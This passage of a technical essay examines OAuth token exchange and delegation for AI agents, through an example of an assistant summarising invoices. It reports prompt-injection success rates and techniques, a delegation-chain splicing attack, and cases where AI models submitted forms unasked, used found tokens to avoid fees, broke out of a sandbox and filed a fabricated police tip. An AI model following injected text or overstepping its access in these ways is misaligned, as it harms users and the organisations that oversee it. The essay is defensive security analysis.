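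We also can't infer that Mara consented just because she didn't object afterwards. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. In the deadline scenario, the user would have received an ordinary inbox summary with one message missing.

### How often models follow injected instructions

The injected case would not matter much in practice if models never followed text like the paragraph in invoice 1187. Some recent models rarely follow such text.

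Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested how often persuasive text planted on websites could redirect agents running on six models. They used copies of six popular websites from REAL, an existing test environment for web agents, and planted the text in places that outsiders can edit, such as the location field of a calendar event. They combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 versions of the text and ran all 630 combinations on each model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted link or button, which happened in 25% of runs overall, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

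Small changes to the text made a large difference. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links. Tailoring the text to the user's task, for example by offering access to "the event details" instead of "the content", increased success by up to nearly six times. A supplier is well placed to do the same, since it can guess that an agent reading an invoice is preparing a summary or a payment.

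In Gray Swan's competition, 464 participants wrote attacks and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

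Later results usually give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a set of these results comparing models available in July. The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

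| Model | Attack success rate | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December |

The July and December tests may have used different attacks, so the small gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon is not enough to rank them. Different attacks could not explain the much larger gap between those two and the models at the bottom of the table. On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

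These figures may overstate the danger. Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to produce, information that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Agents may also behave better at work than in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. The study looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, so it is only indirect evidence of how they respond to injected text.

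However, successful attacks in the competition kept accumulating at a steady rate as participants made more attempts. A supplier that sends an invoice every month gets 15 attempts in 15 months, and an attacker can send the same text to many companies at once.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Later models improved on this. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

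Choosing a resistant model therefore gives a company real protection, and it matters more than most settings on the company's authorization server. But the mail system can't rely on that protection, because the `act` claim identifies the agent, not the model it uses. The team that runs the mail agent could replace a model with a 2% attack success rate with one that has a 94% rate, and the tokens would look the same.

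### Unintended actions without an attacker

Resisting injected text does not prevent an agent from sending an email by mistake. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which no outsider had misled the Claude models. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

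Two of the cases involved working tokens. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a local government's online property map sent access tokens to every visitor's browser in a settings file. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took the tokens from that file and used them to query the map's server directly. In the other, a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor a token. An Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work, and the model used one of these tokens to query a database without paying the fee.

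Neither token came from an OBO exchange, and no user had delegated access to the model. The agencies that issued the tokens intended them for people viewing a map and a dashboard. The tokens still worked for queries that would normally have cost money, because nothing limited them to their intended use.

The case closest to Mara's draft is an evaluation, with no token involved, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An orchestrator would likewise send Mara's draft if it wrongly expected a confirmation step in the mail system.

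Anthropic's newer models are much less likely to use credentials they come across. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The test was built to tempt the models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

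### Intentions that nobody has written down

A last objection is that it is unfair to criticise a token for omitting the grantor's intention, because nobody could write that intention down in full. One of Anthropic's cases supports this, as a model did something that nobody wanted but that its instructions did not explicitly forbid. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

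Testing cannot fill every such gap either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on tests in more limited settings.

Sometimes the user hasn't formed an intention, even an unwritten one. Mara may never have considered whether the summary should include an invoice she is disputing. In that case, no token or policy could contain her answer, so the assistant would have to ask her.

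The objection rules out a complete check, but a partial one can still be useful. Mara could easily have stated a few facts about her task when she gave it to the assistant. In the injected case, she wanted one email, to the finance director, summarising unpaid invoices. A component outside the model could compare the outgoing message with that description and hold back a request to pay into a new account. In the mistaken case, it could detect that the mail agent was about to send an email when she had asked for a draft. It would still let the withdrawn email through if it had only her request from 09:10, because she did want the email sent at that time.

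## Whether authority shrinks when an orchestrator delegates

When Mara's assistant gives the invoice agent its part of the task, it also passes on some of Mara's access. The invoice agent needs to read invoices but not to make payments, even if the assistant has the right to make them. The token the invoice agent obtained in the OBO exchange left out `payments.write` only because the agent didn't request it. An agent following instructions in a supplier's invoice might request all the access it could get.

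### The attenuation rule

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed on may be narrowed but never widened. Let R₀ be the set of rights Mara delegates to the assistant, R₁ the set the invoice agent receives, and so on down the chain. The rule is then:

Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ for every hop i

The same applies to time, so a delegated right should not outlast the right it came from.

A system can apply the rule when one agent delegates to another, or it can check the whole chain when an agent makes a call. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes doing both. At each call, the system drops expired rights and takes the intersection of all the sets of rights in the chain, R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. Suppose the assistant may read invoices and send mail, but the invoice agent has somehow obtained rights to read invoices and make payments. Only reading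 invoices is in both sets, so a payment fails.

The accounting system can't do this calculation with an ordinary OBO token, because the token has a single scope list and its nested `act` entries identify the earlier actors but don't list their rights. Whether authority stays within bounds therefore depends on what the authorization server checks when it issues each token.

The usual attenuation rule only stops authority from growing. A chain in which every agent receives all of Mara's delegated rights also obeys it, because a set is a subset of itself. Authority shrinks only if somebody decides to pass on less. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, go beyond the usual rule and ask that scopes progressively narrow along the chain.

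### What RFC 8693 requires

RFC 8693 mentions a more narrowly scoped token as one possible result of an exchange, but it has no rule on how the new token's scopes must relate to the old one's. In both examples in the appendix, the authorization server copies the scopes unchanged and issues a token that expires later than the original. In the delegation example, the user's token has 50 seconds left and the new token lasts an hour.

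A strict rule would be hard to write at this level. The audience of the token the assistant sends is the invoice agent, while the audience of the new token is the accounting system. If a right means a scope at a particular service, the two tokens have no rights in common, and every such exchange breaks the rule. The comparison makes sense only if scope names mean the same thing across services, as they do in Mara's company, or if somebody maps one service's scopes to another's.

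A request that lists several scopes and several services covers their Cartesian product, every scope at every service, which can make a token broader than its user expects. Suppose the accounting and mail systems both used the generic scopes `read` and `write`. Mara's task needs one right at each system, so the assistant asks for `read write` at both:

| | Accounting system | Mail system |
|---|---|---|
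| `read` | read invoices (needed) | read Mara's mailbox |
| `write` | make payments | send email (needed) |

The request covers four rights, but the task needs only two. With the extra two, an injected instruction could make the agent pay a false bill or search Mara's mail. The excess grows quickly with the number of services. If a task used ten services and needed a different scope at each, a single request would cover 100 rights when the task needed ten.

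The task needs both scopes and both services, so the assistant can't shorten either list. It can instead make two requests, one for `read` at the accounting system and one for `write` at the mail system. Specific scope names such as `invoices.read` and `mail.send` also solve the problem, since `mail.send` has no meaning at the accounting system. Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit the number of services they request, and an authorization server can reject a request that names too many.

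### What authorization servers enforce

Tallam claims that a client in an OBO flow may request and receive scopes that an intermediary in the chain never held. Documentation for real authorization servers supports this.

*Configuring and using token exchange*, the manual for the open-source authorization server Keycloak, states that by default a client can obtain scopes and audiences that the original token lacked. The `audience` field in a request can only remove services. The `scope` field can add any optional scope that an administrator has registered for the requesting client. If a request has no `scope` field, the new token gets the client's own default scopes, whatever the original token contained.

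Keycloak's default still limits the new token's rights, R₁, to rights that are both in U, the set Mara's roles give her, and in C, the set registered for the invoice agent: R₁ ⊆ U ∩ C. Attenuation would also require R₁ to stay within the original token's rights, R₀: R₁ ⊆ R₀ ∩ U ∩ C.

Suppose the assistant sends the invoice agent a token with only `invoices.read`. An administrator has already registered `payments.write` as an optional scope for the invoice agent because another department uses it to pay bills, and Mara is allowed to make payments herself. If a paragraph in an invoice leads the agent to request `payments.write`, Keycloak's default settings allow the server to grant it, even though the assistant's token did not include that scope. Keycloak would reject the request if the administrator had required user consent for the invoice agent and Mara had not consented to payments. It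 would also reject the request if the administrator had turned on an optional policy that limits exchanged scopes to those in the original token.

Curity, another maker of authorization servers, leaves the result to a script that the customer writes. The basic script in Curity's *Implementing Token Exchange* issues any requested scopes that the client has access to, without comparing them with those in the original token. A second script copies the original scopes for most clients but lets specially marked clients request others, in a token that lasts 24 hours.

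Microsoft relies on the advance approvals for the middle service, and its documentation does not mention any comparison with the scopes in the incoming token. A stricter version of RFC 8693 would not change this because, according to the API gateway company Tyk, Entra ID rejects the RFC's grant type.

Tallam's claim is therefore right about what can happen, though a company can configure some servers to prevent it.

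Widening is also a feature that customers want. Keycloak lists insufficient permissions among the ordinary reasons to exchange a token. Curity points out that widening lets the first client hold just enough scope to trigger the next call, rather than every scope that later services need. For example, Mara's assistant could have permission to request a report from the invoice agent without having access to the accounting system. Under a strict subset rule, the assistant, which reads all its sub-agents' reports, would need every right that any of them might use.

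This argument is good for conventional services, whose code determines what they do with the extra access, but weaker for sub-agents. Once a server ignores the original token, only Mara's own rights and the agent's registration limit the invoice agent, and the administrator chose that registration to cover every task the agent might do. A limit specific to Mara's task has to come from the token that the assistant passes on.

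### Tokens that their holders can narrow

Narrowing doesn't have to involve the authorization server. Macaroons, which date from 2014, are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. No later holder can remove them. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work back from the tag to the key. In Mara's task, a macaroon would work as follows:

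1. The issuer has a secret key k. It gives the assistant an identifier and the tag t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).
2. The assistant adds the caveat "read only" and computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "read only"). It sends the invoice agent the identifier, the caveat and t₁, but not t₀.
3. The invoice agent can add its own caveat, such as "before 09:30", by using t₁ as the key for the next tag.
4. The accounting system, which also knows k, recomputes the tags and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks the request against each caveat.

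The invoice agent would need t₀ to remove "read only", but it never received t₀ and can't derive it from t₁. A caveat can also be more precise than a scope name. The assistant could limit the invoice agent to last quarter's unpaid invoices, if the accounting system can check that caveat.

The weakness is in step 4. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) points out that every service that verifies a macaroon holds the key that creates macaroons. This is a bigger problem between two companies that don't fully trust each other than within one company. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one. Its restrictions are written in a variant of the logic language Datalog, so each verifier has to run an engine for that variant.

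| | Exchange at the authorization server | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prevents widening | the server's policy, if the company has set one | the chain of HMAC tags | the chain of signatures |
| What a resource server needs to verify the token | the authorization server's public key | the secret key, or a service that holds it | the issuer's public key and a Datalog engine |
| Contact with the issuer at each hop | required | not required | not required |
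| Issuer's knowledge of each new token | complete | none | none |

Connectivity matters most when agents make many quick calls or work across several organisations. For a few agents inside one company, an extra request to a login service that everyone already depends on adds little burden.

Central exchange looks much better for revocation because the server issues every token and can refuse the next exchange, but it has less control over tokens it has already issued. In Keycloak, revoking an access token doesn't revoke the access tokens obtained from it, which stay valid until they expire, because tracking the whole chain would add too much overhead. If the exchange produced a refresh token, Keycloak does try to revoke the chain.

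When the holder does the narrowing, it also decides how much access to pass on. If the assistant's model makes that decision, a hostile invoice it has already read could manipulate it into passing on its full authority, which the attenuation rule allows. An authorization server or a fixed policy in the assistant's program is less exposed to such manipulation.

### Drafts for attenuated agent tokens

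Several authors published proposals in 2026 to build attenuation into OAuth. None of them is a standard yet.

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) keeps the central exchange and adds the missing rules. The authorization server must reject any requested scope that the original token lacks. The new token must not expire later than the original, and the server must tie it to a key held by the agent that receives it. Under these rules, the invoice agent could not turn a token for `invoices.read` into one for `payments.write`.

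*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets a token's holder narrow the authority it passes on, as with a macaroon. The first token lists the tools that an agent may call and the permitted values of their arguments. Each holder can use its own private key to sign a further token for another agent. The new token includes a hash of its parent, which prevents anyone from attaching it to a different chain.

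Suppose the assistant may send mail to any of three people. It could issue the mail agent a token that allows only the finance director as recipient. The mail agent presents the chain of tokens and signs the particular call, including its arguments. A component in front of the mail system checks every signature and confirms that no token in the chain allows more tools, a wider range of arguments or a longer lifetime than its parent. If a tool has any argument limits, the component rejects arguments that the token doesn't list, so the assistant must also list the email's subject and body in the token.

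On the OAuth working group's mailing list, Neil Madden objected that this design lacks a protection that macaroons have. A macaroon's recipient never gets the earlier tag, but a recipient here sees the parent tokens, which stay valid. He asked what would stop the recipient from reusing them. Niyikiza, who posted as Niki (2026), answered that each token works only with its holder's private key, and that an orchestrator needs to keep its own token while it issues narrower ones to several sub-agents. However, anyone who steals the orchestrator's key gets all its authority until the token expires or the issuer revokes it.

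The draft doesn't define revocation for individual tokens and recommends short lifetimes instead. Niyikiza also acknowledges that the checks rely on every agent in the chain choosing sensible restrictions. A compromised agent can narrow a token to suit an attacker, for example by allowing only the attacker's preferred recipient.

Other drafts take a similar approach. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a client sign a restricted token for another client. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in an HTTP header and requires the verifier to check every link. Asor intends to converge with Niyikiza's proposal, and a September version of that draft builds the chain from ordinary OAuth access tokens. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a claim that records each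 delegation and is meant to prevent agents from gaining rights along the chain.

The many overlapping drafts suggest that the gap is real, but they don't yet give developers a common format. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission without a publication stream, and its current version expires on 17 December 2026.

### Delegation Without Trust

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested whether a sub-agent can exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it when an attacker fully controls the model's output. From this they derived eight requirements, which they used to rate existing standards and the default settings of agent frameworks.

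| Requirement | Token exchange (RFC 8693) | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every hop to a human grant | yes | partial |
| Only narrow authority at each hop | partial | no |
| Tie each token to its holder | no | partial |
| Issue short-lived tokens | yes | yes |
| Rotate keys automatically | no | partial or no |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | no | partial or no |
| Keep a tamper-evident audit record | partial | partial or no |
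| Make access decisions outside the model | no | partial |

The table gives two ratings for MCP where the paper's own tables differ. Both of the paper's tables show that MCP has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The partial rating for token exchange is fair, since the RFC lets a server narrow a token but doesn't require it to.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and saw calls outside the agent's task go through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the MCP specification. A developer who installs one of the three toolkits still has to add the access controls. This doesn't show that the toolkits are defective, because they don't claim to be authorization systems.

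Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a component between the agents and their tools. At each hop, the broker issues a new short-lived token limited to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's identity. It also checks every tool call. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, the broker limited a compromised sub-agent to exactly the actions in its delegated subtask, an average of 1.5 per scenario. Without the broker, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100.

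The experiment's setup largely explains the size of this difference. In the comparison system, the main agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent, so each can do everything the credential allows. The broker's figure equals the size of the subtasks the experiment generated. The study did not test a well-configured OBO system, which would give each agent its own narrow token. In such a system, the invoice agent could read every invoice Mara may see, because `invoices.read` can't single out the unpaid ones from last quarter. That is more than its subtask requires but far less than everything in the company.

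The experiment also starts with a correct list of the actions each subtask needs, skipping the difficult step of deriving that list from a request like Mara's. It didn't use a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi leave that test to future work. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their more modest conclusion is still sound, that if every hop narrows access to the subtask, connecting more systems doesn't increase the damage a compromised sub-agent can do.

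### Misuse within a subtask

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker also blocks confused deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the misuse falls outside the delegated subtask. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction for the invoice agent to make a payment, the broker blocks it because that agent has no right to pay. The broker would still allow the bank-details email from Harbour Metals, because the mail agent is permitted to write to the finance director.

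Attenuated tokens don't control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. Niyikiza's draft lists this among the threats the tokens don't address, and recommends rate limits, audit logs and monitoring as additional controls.

Suppose Mara's company narrows permissions perfectly at every hop. The invoice agent can read only last quarter's unpaid invoices, and the mail agent can write only to the finance director. The invoice agent can still leave an invoice out of its report or change an amount, because writing the report doesn't involve a token. The mail agent can then send the false report, and can send it repeatedly.

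## Whether the record of delegation can be trusted

If the mail agent sends the finance director a false report, somebody at Mara's company will have to find out which agents handled her request. The `act` claim in an OBO token is an obvious place to look, because it can list every agent that has acted for her so far. That list's reliability depends on what the authorization server checked before adding each name.

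### How the act claim records several agents

In the earlier examples, the assistant appeared in tokens only as the client. Suppose the company now registers it as an agent too, and it obtains its token for calling the invoice agent through an exchange. When the invoice agent exchanges that token in turn, the accounting system receives this:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "accounting",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
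  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, the agent using the token now. Each earlier actor is nested one level further in. Mara stays in `sub` throughout, and the claim shows that the invoice agent is acting for her and that the assistant did so before it.

RFC 8693 lets the accounting system consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a call. Earlier actors are "informational only". The company can write a rule that stops the invoice agent from making payments, but not one that refuses a request because the assistant handled it earlier.

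The rule makes sense because the authorization server has just identified the invoice agent but copied the assistant's entry from the old token. McGuinness likewise notes in the proposed actor profile that an earlier actor's presence in a reissued token doesn't mean the current issuer authenticated that actor.

The names can be ambiguous too. Two companies may each have an agent called `invoice-agent`, so McGuinness identifies an actor by both its name and the issuer or namespace the name belongs to. The number of entries also doesn't reliably show how many agents were involved, since at least one implementation adds a new entry for an agent every time that agent exchanges a token.

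### Tokens in the agent's own name

An agent that logs in as itself through the client credentials flow bypasses this record. Its token has `invoice-agent` in `sub` and no mention of Mara or the assistant. A separate draft on telling apart the running copies of an agent (McGuinness, 2026) also puts the copy in `sub` when it acts on its own behalf.

That is correct for a nightly job that no particular person requested. In Mara's task it permanently breaks the chain, because any later exchange starts from a token whose subject is the invoice agent. The accounting system's log will show that the invoice agent read some invoices at 09:05. To connect this with Mara, an investigator has to compare that log with the agents' own logs, which may be inconclusive if the invoice agent was serving several employees at the time.

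A token in the agent's own name can also serve as the actor token in an OBO exchange. It identifies the agent but doesn't show whose task the agent is working on.

### Delegation chain splicing

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, describes how a server can combine genuine tokens from unrelated tasks. The RFC requires the authorization server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same delegation.

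Suppose Mara's company also has a payment agent, which works only for the treasurer. An attacker has taken control of Mara's assistant and has a valid actor token for the payment agent. The assistant sends the authorization server this pair:

| | Subject token | Actor token |
|---|---|---|
| Party it identifies | Mara, with the assistant as current actor | the payment agent |
| Task it came from | Mara's invoice summary | the treasurer's payments |
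| Signature and expiry | valid | valid |

If the server checks only what the RFC requires, it issues a token with Mara in `sub`, the payment agent as the current actor and the assistant as the earlier actor. The token then shows that Mara's assistant passed her task to the payment agent, even though the payment agent never worked for her. The signature doesn't protect against this, because the server did sign the token.

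*Delegation Chain Splicing* gives the example of a hospital where a token makes a report-writing agent from radiology appear to be working for a cancer specialist. Every name in the token belongs to a real person or a registered agent, so nothing looks unusual, and an investigator who relied on it would question the wrong team. Hospitals have to keep accurate logs by law, so a false entry matters even if nobody sees a record they shouldn't.

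The false entry in the spliced token is the current actor, which the RFC expressly allows the accounting system to use in its decisions. That fact answers the objection that earlier actors are informational only, and that anyone who relies on them has misread the standard. The write-up gives a less direct answer, which is that companies use whatever they log, for audits and for questions such as how many agents stood between a person and an action.

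OAuth's assumption that the authorization server is trustworthy doesn't solve this problem, because the server in the example is honest and follows its instructions. The dishonest party is an agent, and a company may run many agents of varying quality.

The evidence for the problem is an analysis of the standard's text. The write-up doesn't demonstrate the attack on any product, and its author assigned the "critical" severity rating. The author used Claude and Gemini for the research and for what the write-up calls independent validation. The write-up also cites a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer's system they came from. That flaw shows how serious careless handling of actor tokens can be, but it was a different mistake.

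Auth0 and Microsoft leave less room for splicing than the RFC does, because Auth0's exchange has no actor token and Microsoft's checks the link between the user's token and the agent's. Splicing is mainly a concern for servers that accept a separate actor token and do only the minimum the RFC requires.

### Matching the audience and checking may_act

Ayesha Dissanayaka (2026), who co-wrote the proposal to name an agent on the consent screen, replied on the working group's mailing list with a possible fix. The server would require the subject token's audience to match the actor token's subject. The assistant obtained its token to call the invoice agent, so that token's audience is `invoice-agent`, but the actor token's subject is `payment-agent`. The server would therefore reject the request.

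Dissanayaka asked whether the server should also check `may_act`, the claim that identifies who may act for the subject. The discussion on the list concluded that it needs both checks, because each misses something:

| Check | Question it answers | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Audience matches actor | Did the server issue this token for this agent? | The assistant can first ask for a new token with the payment agent as its audience. |
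| `may_act` | May this agent act for Mara? | An agent that may act for Mara in one task can turn up in another. |

Suppose Mara does use the payment agent at the end of each month, so her tokens list it in `may_act` as a permitted actor. The `may_act` check would then accept the payment agent in her invoice summary too, although nobody gave it that task. The audience check would catch this, because the token for the summary is meant for the invoice agent.

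The audience check gives no protection if the server issues a matching token to anyone who requests one. When the assistant requests a token for the payment agent, the server must decide whether the assistant may pass Mara's authority to that agent. Neither claim can inform that decision, because the server writes both only after making it.

Dissanayaka suggests that the server could check at this point whether the new agent belongs to a highly trusted group, or notify Mara and ask her. The first check is weak because the payment agent may be among the company's most trusted programs and still have no reason to be involved in an invoice summary. Asking Mara is better, but an assistant that finds its helpers as it works could send her many such questions. Dissanayaka rejects listing every possible helper in Mara's first token, partly because the token could become huge.

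Other difficulties are more practical:

- A busy agent often runs as many copies. The token's audience may be `invoice-agent` while the copy's own token has `invoice-agent-47` as its subject, so a simple comparison fails. The server needs to know which copies belong to which agent.
- A token with several audiences matches several agents, which weakens the check. Tokens for delegation should have only one.
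- When a task crosses between companies, the second company's server can see the audience in the token it receives, but not whether the first server ever compared it with the actor.
- Every handover between agents requires a request to the authorization server. If that server goes down, agents can't pass work to one another, even when no user needs to log in.

Dissanayaka was considering the new check for the consent-screen proposal, but the latest published version of that draft predates the discussion. The working group has since had trouble keeping up with such proposals. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told a meeting on 1 June that 32 agent-related drafts had arrived in six months, seven of them about the mechanics of delegation. The meeting discussed how to sort the drafts but didn't choose among them. Fletcher said OAuth needs "a more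 capable delegation mechanism than sub and act.sub" to represent agents.

The group's charter is changing to allow for this work. The draft charter that the IETF (2026) circulated in May includes an item called "Complex Delegation", which covers agents that act across several organisations, but none of its dated milestones is a delegation document. *Web Authorization Protocol*, the IETF's charter page for the group, now lists an approved charter that mentions automated agents. The programme for the July meeting (IETF, 2026) included a talk on use cases and gaps in agent authorization. No talk title mentioned splicing, though the group may have discussed it under another heading.

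### Who signs for each agent

The checks above are meant to keep false entries out of the record. Several drafts from 2026 instead attach signed evidence to each entry, so that a resource server doesn't have to rely entirely on the issuer of the latest token. How much the server can trust that evidence depends on who signed it.

In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the authorization server that adds an agent signs a receipt containing the server's name, the subject, the agent and the time. Each receipt after the first also contains a hash of the previous one, a short value that changes if anyone alters the original. When the invoice agent joins Mara's task, its receipt includes a hash of the assistant's receipt. If a later server alters the assistant's receipt, the hash no longer matches. The receipts show which server added which agent, but they don't prove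 what scope or audience applied at the time.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds some of that missing information. Its `delegation_chain` claim holds a record of each handover, including the scope that the agent passed on. A record can also contain a rule that a program can enforce. In the paper's example, the rule allows an agent only to check the stock of a single item. The server signs every record, and the agent that hands over the work can sign it too. No scope may be broader than the one before it, so a resource server can verify that authority didn't grow along the way.

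Neither design would have stopped the splice in Mara's company. Both tokens passed the server's checks, so the server would have signed a receipt for the payment agent as well. Under the design by Liu and colleagues, the assistant, which the attacker controls, would have signed as the agent handing over. That signature would still help the investigator by showing that the assistant had brought in the payment agent.

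To prevent the splice, the agent that joins the chain has to sign. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers this as an option. In its declared profiles, only the authorization server vouches for the chain. Its verified profiles also require each agent to sign a proof of its own step. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) similarly has the agent sign a statement that identifies itself, the person it is acting for and the service where it will use the token. An attacker who had copied the payment agent's token couldn't produce such a signature without also stealing the agent's private key.

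Under Prasad and colleagues' verified profiles, the authorization server stores the agents' signed proofs and puts only a running hash, which it signs, in the token. The accounting system can check that the chain is unbroken, but an auditor can examine the agents' signatures only if the server has kept them. McGuinness's design puts the proofs in the token itself, so the accounting system can check them directly, but the token grows with every agent. The accounting system also needs a trusted source of keys for each agent, and a company usually deals with far more agents than authorization servers.

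| Design | Who signs for each agent's step | What a resource server can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Actor profile | nobody separately | an unambiguous name for each agent that the latest server lists |
| Declared actor chain | nobody separately | the latest server's account of the path, or part of it |
| Receipts | the server that added the agent | which server added each agent |
| `delegation_chain` | the server and, optionally, the agent handing over the work | what authority each agent passed on |
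| Verified actor chain | the agent taking the step | that the chain is unbroken |
| Hop proofs | the agent that joins | that the agent agreed to act for this person at this service |

McGuinness acknowledges two weaknesses in hop proofs. An agent signs its proof before the token exists, so anyone who holds the proof can put it in another token for the same person, agent and service until the proof expires. Combining proofs with receipts can prevent this. The proofs also protect only resource servers that require them, since an authorization server could falsely record an agent's participation and leave out the proof.

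For a single company with one authorization server, matching the tokens at the exchange is the better first step. The server rejects a mismatched pair before it issues anything, and agents don't need signing keys. Signed evidence is more useful when the party reading the record doesn't trust every server that contributed to it. All of these designs are individual drafts. McGuinness accepts that they overlap and leaves open whether they should merge.

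### Carrying an identity to another company

Suppose the invoice agent wants to confirm that the goods on an invoice arrived, and the delivery records belong to a freight company. The freight company has its own authorization server, and its systems don't accept tokens from Mara's employer. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how the agent can get a token that works there:

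1. The invoice agent finds the freight company's authorization server.
2. It exchanges Mara's token at her own company's server. In return it gets a grant, a signed JWT whose audience is the freight company's server.
3. It presents the grant to that server.
4. The freight company's server verifies the signature with a key from Mara's company, works out who Mara is and issues its own access token.
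5. The agent uses this token to read the delivery records.

The two companies must first agree to trust each other. The grant should have only one audience, so that the freight company's server can't pose as the agent and present it to a third company. In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' example, the grant lasts 60 seconds. They are also stricter about scope than RFC 8693, requiring the first server to verify that the agent isn't asking for more than its existing token allows.

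This method is much closer to becoming a standard than the drafts on signed evidence. It is a working-group document, and in August 2026 the version by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was queued for publication as a proposed standard.

But it doesn't guarantee that the record of delegation stays intact, because either server may add, change or remove claims. There are good reasons to allow this, since the freight company may know Mara under a different identifier and doesn't need to know how her employer organises its agents. Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't specify how the servers should represent the information they carry over, so the freight company's token might list Mara and both agents, or only Mara. If it lists only Mara, nobody can tell from the delivery system's log that an agent made the request.

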